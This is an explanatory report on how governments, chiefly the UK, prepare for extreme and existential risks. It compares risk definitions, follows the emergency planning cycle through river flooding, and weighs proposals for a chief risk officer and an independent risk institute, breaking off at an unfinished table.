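# How governments prepare for extreme catastrophic risks

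## What extreme risks are and how governments prepare for emergencies

Extreme risks are global threats that could kill a large share of humanity, cause its extinction, or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and the misuse or failure of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). To deal with these threats, governments mostly rely on arrangements they built for more ordinary emergencies. The United Kingdom, for instance, uses the same crisis framework for storms, strikes and new viruses.

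Much of the official work on the subject dates from the Covid-19 pandemic and the years just after it. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed a programme of reform for the UK government. Six months later, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) after an inquiry that heard 85 witnesses. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, whose definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The three texts use the same terms with different meanings.

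### Three sets of definitions

Ord and colleagues divide extreme risks into two classes. A global catastrophic risk could kill very many people, or destroy much else of value, around the world. As a rough guide, researchers often write about disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. An existential risk could cause humanity's premature extinction or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Ord and colleagues would therefore count a war as an existential catastrophe even if a few million people survived, if they had no prospect of ever rebuilding a civilisation.

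Congress defines existential risk more narrowly in the U.S. Code, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A war that left survivors would therefore count as a global catastrophic risk instead. That term covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and the definition sets no minimum death toll. A third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is broader than either. It covers threats that could cause systemic failure of critical infrastructure *or* significant harm to human civilisation, so, read literally, it includes the collapse of a single country's power grid.

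The House of Lords committee found no single accepted definition of extreme risk and chose a broad one that covers high-impact events that would damage many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives, at "global, national or regional levels". A cyber attack that blacked out Britain for weeks but affected no other country would meet this definition, but not the one in *Future Proof*, which requires global reach.

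These choices determine which dangers count as extreme risks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), the team at the research organisation RAND that wrote the first assessment under the American Act, considered whether climate change could be a global catastrophe for health. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) quotes their finding that no published study suggested a single event that would kill a quarter of the population, about two billion people, which was the threshold set by one earlier report. Pielke concludes that climate change is not an existential risk. The Lords committee included ice-sheet collapse and large-scale permafrost melting among its examples of extreme risk, but this does not contradict Pielke's conclusion, because the committee used a lower threshold.

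### The planning cycle, followed through a flood

The UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), central government's crisis management manual, sets out eight stages of work on any emergency, from anticipation to learning. River flooding in England shows how these stages work together.

Preparing for an emergency starts with identifying the danger. In the UK, the environment department, Defra, is responsible for identifying flood risks. Under the government's *Terms of Reference Flood Resilience Taskforce*, the Met Office (the national weather service) and the Flood Forecasting Centre supply a long-term outlook.

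Defra then assesses the risk by describing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. In the UK government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the scenario for river flooding is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The assessment goes into the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and a public version goes into the national risk register, where officials score each risk for likelihood and impact.

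A flood is an acute risk, a discrete event that calls for an emergency response. Officials treat climate change as a chronic risk, which does damage continuously over years, and analyse it separately. The two kinds of risk interact. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences, estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding today and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050.

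The Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others, then names a lead department for each type of emergency. According to the UK government's *Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, this is usually the ministry that already makes policy in the area and has the expertise. Defra therefore leads on preventing, preparing for and responding to floods in England, and the ministry for housing and local government takes over for the recovery. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements. The lead department also works out which other bodies must act and makes sure that each knows its part.

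The department responsible for a risk also plans for it. Defra's *Flooding in England lead government department plan* covers the central response and the knock-on effects in Defra's other areas, such as water and food supply, waste and farming. Police, fire services, councils and health bodies have their own legal duty to assess risks and write plans, because the British system leaves each decision to the lowest level that can handle it.

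Governments need to test their emergency plans. According to a ministerial statement from November 2025, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), Defra and the Environment Agency had run exercises to test their national coordination arrangements in the preceding months. The Flood Forecasting Centre also trained more than 1,500 responders on flood warnings, according to the UK government's *Government taskforce meets in Hull to boost flood preparedness*.

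The UK responds to flooding at three levels. Local services handle most incidents. If they need national help, the lead department coordinates it. At the highest level, ministers make collective decisions in COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model* lists localised flooding among the emergencies for which ministers typically do not convene COBR. The storms of January 2026 required a higher-level response. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes severe disruption and widespread utility failures from storms Goretti, Ingrid and Chandra, and two emergency alerts sent to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The COBR Directorate coordinates the response in such cases. The government created it in 2025 by merging the unit for short-term crises with the one for long-term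 preparation. The Cabinet Office itself leads the response to a whole-system emergency, which affects so many parts of society at once that no single department can manage it.

The last step is to learn from the emergency. Storm Chandra and the spring tides of February drove waves into houses on the seafront in Torcross, Devon, and officials were still assessing some of the damage late that month, according to a reply on Parallel Parliament (2026). In March a minister told the UK Parliament that the government's flood taskforce had met to review the national and local response to the winter's floods, and that the government would spend £4.2 billion on flood defences over three years.

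The purpose of all this is resilience, the capacity to withstand a disruption and recover from it, whatever its cause. Floods suit the cycle unusually well because they happen most winters, which lets planners correct earlier mistakes, and because the defences protect many of the people who pay for them.

### Why the cycle tends to fail for extreme risks

Researchers, parliamentary committees and practitioners give several reasons why governments prepare less for extreme risks than the stakes warrant. These reasons are based more on argument and British experience than on measurement.

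Learning is the stage that most obviously fails. Ord and colleagues observe that an existential catastrophe allows no meaningful recovery and so, by definition, has no precedent. Departments therefore have no earlier response to review. Assessment is also harder, because analysts estimate likelihood partly from historical data. Planners can misjudge even smaller catastrophes with a long history. Before Covid-19, British officials based their worst-case pandemic on influenza and projected 100 deaths from a novel infectious disease. Exercises can partly substitute for experience. Exercise Pegasus, which the Cabinet Office describes as the largest pandemic exercise in British history, brought ministries, local responders and outside bodies together over three core days. But whoever designs an exercise has to choose which disaster to simulate, and may choose wrongly, as the pandemic planners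 did.

The benefits also go largely to other people. The United Kingdom has a little under 1% of the world's population, so if it pays to make a global pandemic less likely, more than 99% of the people it protects live elsewhere. Every other government can make the same calculation and wait for somebody else to pay. The Global Challenges Foundation, in *Conclusion*, finds weak accountability and a lack of multilateral coordination across most of the global risks it follows. The benefits of reducing existential risks are spread even more widely, because most of the beneficiaries are not yet born and have no vote. This argument applies most strongly to prevention. A stockpile of masks or a sturdier power grid serves the country that bought it, so national self-interest can justify a good deal of preparation for coping with a disaster, even if that preparation does little to prevent one.

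Elections further discourage governments from planning for the long term. Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly over the century, that gives a chance of 1 − (5/6)^(1/20), or about 0.9%, in any one five-year parliament. More than 99 governments in 100 would leave office without a catastrophe, and with nothing visible to show for the money they had spent on preparing for one. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, but a lower figure would give governments even less incentive to spend. The House of Lords committee saw the same pattern in much less exotic cases. It found that prevention costs significantly less than response, but that government has a "traditional disincentive" to spend against risks that may never materialise, especially improbable and severe ones. The UK government's risk assessments also have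 short horizons, judging the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years and that of malicious threats over two.

In the UK, each risk belongs to the ministry responsible for the relevant policy. This works for floods, but less well when the damage crosses several policy areas. Severe space weather, a burst of solar activity that can disable electronics, has no single lead in the government's list of risks. The Met Office assesses it, while three ministries prepare for its effects on satellites, aviation and the electricity network. The list's only volcanic entry covers eruptions that disrupt air traffic, and it belongs to the transport department. An eruption big enough to dim the sun and ruin harvests worldwide would cause a food shortage and perhaps public disorder in Britain, which other ministries handle. Where no lead is clear, the Cabinet Office coordinates until the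 prime minister's office chooses one. This can work in the first days of a crisis, but it does little to ensure that a ministry seeks funding for preparation in the years before.

Finally, attention to preparedness fades after a crisis. Ord and colleagues compared the public mood after Covid-19 to an immune response, strong at first and bound to weaken. Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'* covers a formerly secret review of crisis capabilities at the centre of British government. The review found no mechanism for carrying experience into the next crisis, and found that people gave preparation less priority than their busy day jobs. In Civil Service World's *Crises can strike at any moment*, the disaster planner Lucy Easthope complains that new governments, and even new cabinets, "stubbornly refuse to open the old filing cabinets", though she acknowledges that protocol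 may forbid it. She thinks many of the plans and lessons from the 1970s to the 1990s still hold good.

Inattention does not fully explain why Britain was unprepared for Covid-19. Officials had ranked a pandemic in the top tier of security risks for a decade, but the government failed to act on that ranking. This fits badly with Pielke's account, in which expertise clusters around familiar hazards and Covid-19 followed a long period of little concern about pandemics. British interest in pandemics has also continued since then, and the government published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026 that drew on the first findings from Pegasus. Ord and colleagues had warned in 2021 against "fighting the last war", and it is much less clear whether the effort extends to disasters that nobody remembers.

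### The points in dispute

Most people who write on the subject accept some version of this diagnosis but disagree about the remedy, starting with who should be responsible. Ord and colleagues want a chief risk officer, a senior official accountable for how the whole government manages risk. Others argue that responsibility belongs with the departments, which have the expertise and the budgets. Either arrangement also leaves open who should check the work, and whether a body inside government can be frank about the government's own plans.

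People also disagree about what to assess, and whether a register of separate scenarios can capture dangers that are very unlikely, very large or slow. This overlaps with a disagreement about what to prepare for. The House of Lords committee wanted to move from forecasting discrete risks towards building general resilience, whereas much of *Future Proof* consists of measures against two named threats, biological agents and AI. Views on cost differ too. Ord and colleagues thought that tens of millions of pounds would pay for a great deal of progress, compared with a cost for Covid-19 of more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The committee report on the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) was less optimistic, and cited US intelligence analysts as saying that improbable, high-impact events may be difficult and expensive to prepare for.

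In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues also urged Britain to rule out one use of AI in advance. They proposed keeping AI systems out of nuclear command, control and communications, which a state uses to detect an attack and order a nuclear strike, and pressing other countries to do the same. People still disagree about whether governments should rule out any use of AI beforehand, and about what such a promise would be worth.

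## Proposals made before 2021

The idea of a national chief risk officer appeared 14 years before Ord and colleagues recommended one to the British government in 2021. It began as an analogy with large companies and spread through the insurance industry and development banks. Official advisers in Britain meanwhile asked only for better analysis by existing departments. The early proposals mostly dealt with disasters on a national scale, and few specified what the new officer or board could require a ministry to do.

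### A corporate model for governments

The earliest of these proposals is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007*. The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings of business and political leaders, prepared the report with partners including the reinsurer Swiss Re and the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. The report followed 23 risks over a ten-year horizon, and the experts consulted for it thought that none had improved since the year before. It suggested appointing a "Country Risk Officer" to help governments catch up.

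The Forum modelled the Country Risk Officer on the chief risk officer of a large company, who compares all of the company's risks. The Country Risk Officer would rank dangers that belong to different ministries. The Forum argued mainly that this would allow better trade-offs between the priorities of ministries that otherwise consider only their own areas. It added that one measure often protects against several risks. For example, a building that can withstand an earthquake is also more likely to withstand an explosion. A ministry responsible only for earthquakes has little reason to count the protection against explosions, but an officer who looks at all the risks would count it. Officers from different countries could also meet to coordinate their work on global risks.

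The World Economic Forum's proposed officer would concentrate on strategy and leave day-to-day management to others. The proposal did not include a budget for the officer or any power to overrule a minister. This is a serious gap, because a trade-off usually leaves one ministry with less than it wanted, and someone has to impose that decision.

Two years later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of what were then 30 democracies, took up the idea in *Innovation in Country Risk Management*, which compared Britain, Canada, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. All six had a single policy framework for natural disasters, accidents and terrorism, and a high-level committee to coordinate it. Several, however, had no systematic way to evaluate their decisions or learn from crises. Britain was an exception. In 2008 it surveyed more than 900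 groups of emergency responders about their readiness, and 95% replied. The survey found that planning had become more widespread since 2006, especially for pandemic influenza, but that training and exercises lagged behind. The government kept the results confidential, so outsiders could not use them to hold it to account.

One of the OECD's three options for improvement was a Country Risk Officer with more duties than the Forum had suggested. This officer would combine separate agencies' technical assessments into one tool for investment decisions, distribute risk-management standards and oversee how government bodies applied them. The officer might also measure the performance of the high-level committees. The officer's independence mattered because ministers are "beholden to defend the best interests of their institutions".

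Another option was an independent national risk institute, staffed by experts from several disciplines, which would send its recommendations directly to the head of government. If the head of government then instructed ministries to reflect those recommendations in their budget proposals, the institute would have real influence over spending. The remaining option was to open ministers' deliberations to comment from industry, scientists and civil society.

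The OECD also reported that officials in certain countries worried that centralising risk management would lead departments outside the new structure to neglect their own duties. The comparison with companies has limits too, because a company can decide where to operate and how many workers it has to protect, whereas a state is responsible for a permanent population and territory and has to weigh fairness as well as cost.

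Insurers had commercial reasons to support the idea. They found it hard to work out which agency held the data they needed for their catastrophe models, and the OECD thought a Country Risk Officer could help them. The OECD had consulted Swiss Re for its study. At the launch of the Forum's *Global Risks 2010*, Swiss Re's chief risk officer, Raj Singh, again urged governments to appoint country risk officers, according to Risk.net's *Singh: downturn provides opening for national catastrophe insurance*. He also hoped governments would transfer more of their catastrophe risk to the capital markets. Insurers' commercial interest may help to explain why so much of the early discussion was about insurable losses.

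### Better analysis in Britain

The British Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence commissioned the *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012) from the Government Office for Science. For the review, 13 outside experts considered how officials could better identify, assess and manage unlikely disasters.

The panel thought a lack of imagination was a large part of the problem. Experts often dismiss an improbable idea because their colleagues consider it improbable, and organisations may ignore a problem that seems too complex. The panel's example was an earthquake that had recently struck Japan, which was larger than scientists had thought possible on that segment of the fault. To counter this lack of imagination, the panel suggested consulting people from many disciplines and using "red teams", groups whose job is to find the weaknesses in a plan. It also wanted officials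 to use probabilities where they could, because a worst-case flood and a worst-case tornado are difficult to compare if one is much more likely than the other.

The panel made 11 recommendations, seven for all departments and four for the Cabinet Office. They included better early-warning systems, reviews of near misses, more attention to risks that compound one another, and stronger scientific scrutiny of the National Risk Assessment, the forerunner of the NSRA. None called for a new office or officer. The language was also mild. The panel asked the Cabinet Office to "encourage" departments to keep a database of experts and "consider" additional methods of assessment, with no consequence for departments that did neither.

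By 2021, at least some of this advice had not had its full effect. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) included an assessment by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought the NSRA could still benefit from more outside expertise, the panel's first recommendation nine years earlier. They also found that the government had no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism to ensure that departments' risk plans were adequate. Hilton and Baylon were not neutral, since they wanted reform, but their findings suggest that general advice to every department is easy to carry out only in part.

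The Blackett panel's examples were fairly conventional, such as a storm surge overtopping the Thames Barrier or severe space weather. Soon afterwards, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report included a chapter that addressed human extinction. The chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), argued that policymakers need to take account of unlikely risks that could end humanity prematurely. The adviser's office published it as an outside contribution that did not represent government policy.

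### Boards and officers in developing countries

According to the World Bank's *Better Risk Management Can Unlock Opportunities, Prevent Crises, and Protect Poor* (2013), illness, bad weather and economic crises are a large part of why families become poor and stay poor. Fear of such shocks also does harm. Farmers with rainfall insurance are more willing to spend money on fertiliser and seeds, while those without it may keep their savings in cash for the next drought. The Bank therefore wanted governments to manage risk well enough for people to take some risks themselves.

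The main institutional recommendation of the World Bank's report was a national risk board. The Bank's *Managing risk for development* (2013) explains that the board would assess risks systematically and coordinate public and private action on them. It could be a new agency or a reform of existing bodies, according to a passage of the report reposted by the blogger jkelvynrichards (2014). *Risk and Opportunity* (2014), the Bank's slides for a presentation in Australia, adds that the board should both advise and implement. This would make its advice harder to ignore, but the board would also be judging its own work.

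The World Bank's *World Development Report 2014* (2013) recommended fiscal councils, which are independent bodies that monitor whether a government's borrowing is sustainable. To protect them from political pressure, it advised competitive appointments, long terms, independent budgets and evaluation by other countries' councils. By 2012, 22 national governments had created a fiscal council of some kind. But the Bank thought it unrealistic to hand fiscal policy over to a council entirely, because decisions about taxes and spending are political. The same objection would probably apply to a risk officer with the power to order ministries to spend money.

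In 2013 the World Bank reported that Singapore already had a national risk board and that Morocco, Jamaica and Rwanda were considering one. The OECD had described Singapore's arrangements in 2009. A Strategy Committee of permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in the ministries, met every quarter under the head of the civil service. The finance ministry kept a master list of risks, and ministries took responsibility for groups of related risks and proposed measures against them. Proposals that addressed the most important risks received priority in the annual budget. This gave ministries a financial reason to cooperate without an outside officer giving them orders. However, the heads of those same ministries oversaw the system, so it provided little independent oversight.

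The officer model advanced furthest in the Caribbean. CCRIF, an insurance facility through which Caribbean governments pool their disaster risk, presented it to donors in 2013. *Introducing the concept of Country Risk Officers* (2013) describes a small group of people with time to think about the future, free of "day-to-day routine", but the same slides also give the officer a good deal of routine work, such as compiling a national risk map and carrying out catastrophe plans. CCRIF also thought, based on other countries' experience, that direct support from the head of government was a common factor in success.

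Four years later CCRIF and the Caribbean Development Bank started a project to put the idea into practice. According to the bank's *CDB and CCRIF Launch Integrated Sovereign Risk Management in the Caribbean Project* (2017), a key part was establishing country risk officers or coordinators in senior government positions. The sponsors hoped better risk management would help countries keep their credit ratings and attract cheaper finance.

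It is unclear whether any government in the region went on to appoint a country risk officer. The Caribbean Development Bank's *2nd Wider Caribbean Regional Risk Conference 2025* (2025) describes notable progress since the first conference in 2022, but also continuing problems, including a need for more cohesive institutions and sustained political commitment. The bank's president, Daniel Best, complained that development responses were too often "designed in isolation, implemented in silos", which is the problem country risk officers were supposed to solve.

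### The designs compared

The table compares the proposals by the risks they cover, who is accountable, what that person or body can compel, how independent it is, and who pays.

| Proposal | Risks covered | Who is accountable | Power to compel | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: country risk officer, 2007 | 23 global risks over ten years | One officer, for strategy | None stated | Works within government | Not specified |
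| OECD: country risk officer, 2009 | Natural disasters, terrorism and pandemics | One officer | Oversees risk standards across government | Independent of ministries | Not specified |
| OECD: national risk institute, 2009 | As above | Expert staff, advising the head of government | Ministries may have to reflect its advice in their budgets | Independent | Ministries pay for the measures |
| Government Office for Science: Blackett Review, 2012 | Unlikely, high-impact risks to the UK | Existing departments | None | Outside experts advise and scrutinise | Existing resources |
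| World Bank: national risk board, 2013 | Health, weather, economic and other shocks | The board | Implements as well as advises | New agency or reformed existing bodies | The Bank offers advice and loans |
| CCRIF: country risk officer, 2013 | Natural, economic, technological and social risks | One officer | Coordinates departments and carries out plans | Relies on the head of government's support | CCRIF sought donors' interest |

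The proposal for an officer came first, and in 2012 the Blackett panel asked for less than the OECD had suggested for the same country three years earlier, so the proposals did not progress from better analysis to stronger offices. The officer's proposed powers did grow over time. The Forum's officer would think strategically, and the OECD's would also oversee standards. Ord went further in 2021 and proposed an officer who could assign each risk to a minister and hold the minister to account for it.

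That power was the most distinctive part of Ord's design, since the OECD had already suggested an officer and an independent institute as separate options. Ord wanted both, with the institute auditing the officer's work. His call for regular assessments of the country's vulnerability also had a partial precedent in the survey of responders that Britain ran in 2006 and 2008.

The earlier institutional proposals focused much less on the very worst outcomes. The World Economic Forum listed pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction alongside a fall in the dollar and a slowdown in China. Its highest category for loss of life was "more than 1,000,000", so an officer who used that scale to set priorities would have had no particular reason to put a war that killed two billion people ahead of one that killed two million. The OECD's officer would have dealt with events that have grave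 consequences for one country. Beckstead and Ord's 2014 case for taking extinction seriously was therefore largely separate from the discussion of officers and boards until the British proposals of 2021 combined the two.

The proposals gave the least attention to funding. The clearest answer came from Singapore, where a system already in use was linked to the annual budget. Ord suggested giving the British officer £4.14 million a year to start carrying out reforms, which would cover research and planning but very little equipment or infrastructure. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) lists how much resilience people want, and who should pay for it, among the political questions that the country had still not answered.

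## The case for a chief risk officer and an independent check

The early proposals for a national risk officer left out most of the practical details, such as how many staff the officer would need and what would happen if a ministry ignored the officer's advice. In 2021 Ord supplied many of these details for Britain. Over the next three years, two parliamentary committees and a public inquiry proposed their own designs. All of them wanted someone outside the departments to examine the country's preparations for its worst emergencies, but they differed over whether that person should also have power over ministers.

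### Why departments might need a supervisor

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the NSRA in 2021, had very little power over other ministries. It could encourage them to plan together and settle disputes between them, but it did not formally audit their plans. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, described this approach to the House of Lords committee as "carrot rather than stick". Sir Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, asked who held the stick and found it difficult to see any mechanism above the departments.

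Witnesses thought this left gaps wherever a risk involved more than one ministry. Charlotte Pickles, the director of the think tank Reform, gave the example of the Department for Education, which had no pandemic policy of its own. In an exercise on the combined effects of Covid-19 and Brexit, the Ministry of Defence found signs that departments were planning in isolation, without understanding how much they would depend on one another. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, later reached much the same conclusion. *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* (Markson, 2022) quotes its complaint that "no-one in government is tasked with forming an overarching view" of risks to the whole system.

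Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the House of Lords committee that appointing a minister for resilience would not work. The minister would be short of money for the usual reasons, and would never have the rank to make the chancellor and the prime minister spend more on something that was not happening. The committee shared his doubts and proposed an independent body instead. But Letwin's argument also applies to a chief risk officer, who would rank below any minister. An official can win such a dispute only by using the authority of somebody more powerful or by making the dispute public. Ord relied mostly on the authority of others, and the later designs mostly on publicity.

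### Ord's three lines of defence

The most detailed design is Ord's *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (2021), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord took the structure from business, where many firms have three "lines of defence" against risk. Operating units own the risks they take, a central function oversees them, and an independent body audits both. For government, Ord proposed small units inside ministries as the first line, a chief risk officer as the second and a new research institute as the third.

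Eight risk ownership units, each with two to six civil servants, would handle extreme risks day to day. Five would focus on particular dangers: AI, biological threats, extreme climate change, threats to defence and computer systems, and failure of the electricity grid. The climate unit, for example, would try to make sure policy took account of warming of more than six degrees, which Ord thought had a probability of about 5%. The other three would work on research, Britain's international role, and the official rules for assessing risks and public spending. Ord wanted each unit to belong fully to its department rather than become an outpost of the chief risk officer.

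Most of the units would mainly coordinate other people's work. The AI unit would consist of a head, an official to liaise with the chief risk officer and another to liaise with the rest of the department. Only the biological and research units would have officials working on specific projects, such as getting suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous pathogens.

The chief risk officer would be responsible for risk management across government. Besides assigning risks to ministers, the officer would check departments' plans, give departments expert help, train officials and regularly assess the country's vulnerability. Ord meant the vulnerability assessment to supplement the usual scores for likelihood and impact. Assessors would consider how strong existing defences were and how fast a threat would develop, so two equally likely disasters could get different priorities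 if Britain had good defences against only one.

Ord wanted the chief risk officer to hold ministers to account for their plans, but his list of powers includes no penalty for a minister who refuses to act. Only the prime minister can dismiss a minister, so the officer would depend on the prime minister's backing. Ord partly recognised this, writing that the officer would need "strong and vocal support" from politicians and from the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant.

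The National Extreme Risks Institute would be a separate legal entity outside government, with a staff of 13. Six would be specialists, one each for AI, biosecurity, climate, defence, the electricity grid and the government's management of extreme risks. The rest would run the institute, publicise its work and raise money. Ord wanted to recruit former civil servants as well as academics, so that the institute's recommendations would be practical for officials to carry out. The institute would audit the government's work and send recommendations to the chief risk officer, who would decide which to implement.

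This creates a potential conflict of interest, because the institute would sometimes audit policies it had recommended. The problem is familiar in business. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, accepts in *Unpicking the Three Lines* that independent auditors may advise an organisation on its standards, but only with the right safeguards.

To protect the officer's independence, Ord added an oversight committee chaired by the head of the institute. The officer would report to both the chair and the Cabinet Secretary, and so could take a warning to someone outside the civil service if the Cabinet Secretary ignored it. However, the head of the institute would then supervise an officer whom the institute also advised and audited, which is a lot of influence for one unelected person.

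It is also unclear where the officer would sit. Ord thought the office should ideally be an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which was part of the Cabinet Office. He also thought the officer's team should ideally be a non-departmental public body, which works at arm's length from ministers. An office inside the Cabinet Office would be closer to the people who make decisions, but one at arm's length could criticise them more easily. Professor Brian Collins, a witness to the House of Lords committee, said that "the length of the arm is critical" and wanted a body some distance from government but not too far.

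*Three lines of defence*, Ord's earlier written evidence to the same committee, gave the job to a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks. That official would have taken over the NSRA and the secretariat's existing risks team, but the proposal did not yet include the power to assign risks to ministers. The deputy adviser would have joined an established security staff, whereas a chief risk officer would have to build up a position from nothing. Ord also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. Private money could protect the institute from government cuts, but it might also give donors some influence over what the institute examined.

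### What the money would buy

Ord worked out the cost of each post, including salary, pension and office space. The chief risk officer would earn £120,000 a year and the director of the institute £80,000.

| Part of the design | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight risk ownership units | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Chief risk officer and office | 11 | £0.999 million |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | 13 | £1.02 million |
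| First measures, chosen by the officer | Varies | £4.14 million |
| Total, as Ord gives it | | £8.26 million |

The three running costs add up to about £4.10 million, slightly less than the £4.12 million that Ord used in his total. They would pay for 48 people. More than half of the money for first measures, £2.19 million, would go on AI, mostly to hire government technical specialists. Another £318,000 would pay for an official to connect bioscientists with the security services, and for that official's meetings and commissioned papers.

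Several of the most expensive measures had no cost estimate yet, including a pool of free computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues later estimated that this would cost £35 million a year, more than four times the cost of the whole risk-management scheme. The £8.3 million would therefore pay for people to identify what Britain needed and press for it, while the departments or the Treasury would have to fund most of the work itself.

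### The version in *Future Proof*

Ord and colleagues presented the same structure to the government in June 2021, with some changes. They wanted the departmental units to cover ordinary risks as well as extreme ones, and the government to identify the best departments for each risk before creating the units. Ministers would remain accountable for the risks in their departments.

The institute gained more protection. It would answer to Parliament and ideally be funded by an endowment, so that ministers could not punish it by cutting its budget. It would publish a major report alongside each NSRA and each Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. It would also point out extreme risks that were not clearly any minister's responsibility. A member of Parliament could chair the oversight committee instead of the institute's head, so that influence would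 be less concentrated than under the proposal in Ord's working paper.

Ord and colleagues also wanted the institute's experts to have security clearance. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies, already scrutinised parts of the NSRA, but its chair, Ian Lisk, told the House of Lords committee that some member agencies did not have the clearance to review the more secret material. An independent institute without clearance would have the same difficulty, and ministers could dismiss its criticisms by saying that it had not seen all the material.

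Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their scheme could create another isolated institution. They replied that the main problem was a lack of accountability, more than a lack of coordination. Without an officer responsible for risk, they argued, government would keep putting off work on it in favour of more urgent business. This describes the incentives fairly but does not entirely answer the objection. The Department for Education's lack of a pandemic policy was a failure of coordination, and an officer could make the health secretary fully accountable for pandemics without anyone writing a plan for schools.

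They also offered a cheaper option, extending the remit of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. This would keep the independent audit but lose the institute's expertise in extreme risks. In 2021 the audit office investigated preparations for the pandemic, and the Public Accounts Committee used its findings. Gareth Davies, the head of the office, said in its report *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* that government needed to define how much risk it was willing to take with whole-system emergencies. The office found this important gap with its existing staff and powers, but only more than a year after the pandemic began. An auditor of extreme risks would have to find such gaps before an emergency, when there is less evidence and less public interest.

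### Three rival designs

The House of Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience in December 2021. Like Ord's team, it would be a non-departmental body under a Government Chief Risk Officer, but the officer's job would be very different. The office would set standards of preparation, audit departments against them and publish its own analysis of how ready the country was. It could commission research and set up temporary expert groups. A permanent advisory council would challenge the office's work, and a digital library would hold the lessons of past exercises and emergencies.

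Departments would still manage the risks. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat would bring departments together in working groups on the biggest shared dangers, and a committee of ministers would discuss the results. The committee behind these proposals said the secretariat did not have enough power to compel departments to cooperate. It recommended audits, annual reports and debates in Parliament rather than giving the secretariat power to command departments. A new joint committee of both Houses would have access to the NSRA and scrutinise the government's plans.

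The audits could embarrass a department that had neglected its duties, because the office would look for failures to invest and estimate what they might cost. However, ministers would sign off the annual reports before they reached Parliament. A minister who had signed a report would find it hard to disown later, but might be tempted to soften it first. The UK Government replied that it would fold both the office and the officer into a wider programme of reform.

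In March 2022, the Public Accounts Committee called for an independent chief risk officer to lead the government's risk specialists and "constructively challenge" its senior leaders. The committee modelled the role on the chief medical and scientific officers, who advise across departments without running them. The risk officer would have authority to set a strategic direction and bring together the expertise and skills that government needed for system-wide risks. This authority would cover government's general ability to manage risk, but would not allow the officer to order a minister to rewrite a particular plan.

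The comparison with doctors and scientists helps the committee's case because it shows that British government can accommodate senior advisers who work across departments. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, made this point when she complained of "real institutional resistance" to a risk officer, according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer*. But a chief medical officer can draw on a profession and a body of science. There is much less agreed science on preparing for a disaster that has never happened, so ministers would probably find it easier to ignore a risk officer's advice.

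The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Baroness Hallett, proposed the third rival design in July 2024. The last of the ten recommendations listed in its *About this module* is an independent statutory body for whole-system emergencies. The body would advise the UK government and the devolved administrations on strategy, assess their planning, and recommend what capacity they need. It would also consult charities, community groups and directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people. Because legislation takes time, the Inquiry wanted a temporary, non-statutory version within 12 months.

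Hallett also recommended abolishing the lead department system for whole-system emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments, help them correct problems and refer unresolved ones to a committee of senior ministers. Like Ord, the Inquiry proposed that one organisation manage risk and another assess it independently, but it chose an existing ministry for the first role rather than a chief risk officer.

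The statutory body could not order governments to follow its advice, but another of the Inquiry's recommendations would make that advice harder to ignore. Each government would report to its legislature at least every three years on the recommendations it had received and whether it had accepted them. It would also have to publish an analysis comparing the costs of living with each risk against the costs of reducing it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* statement, Hallett called the new body her most important proposal, but ministers did not take it up (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

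### What each design could compel

| Design | What it could require | Whom it answers to | Manages risk or judges others |
|---|---|---|---|
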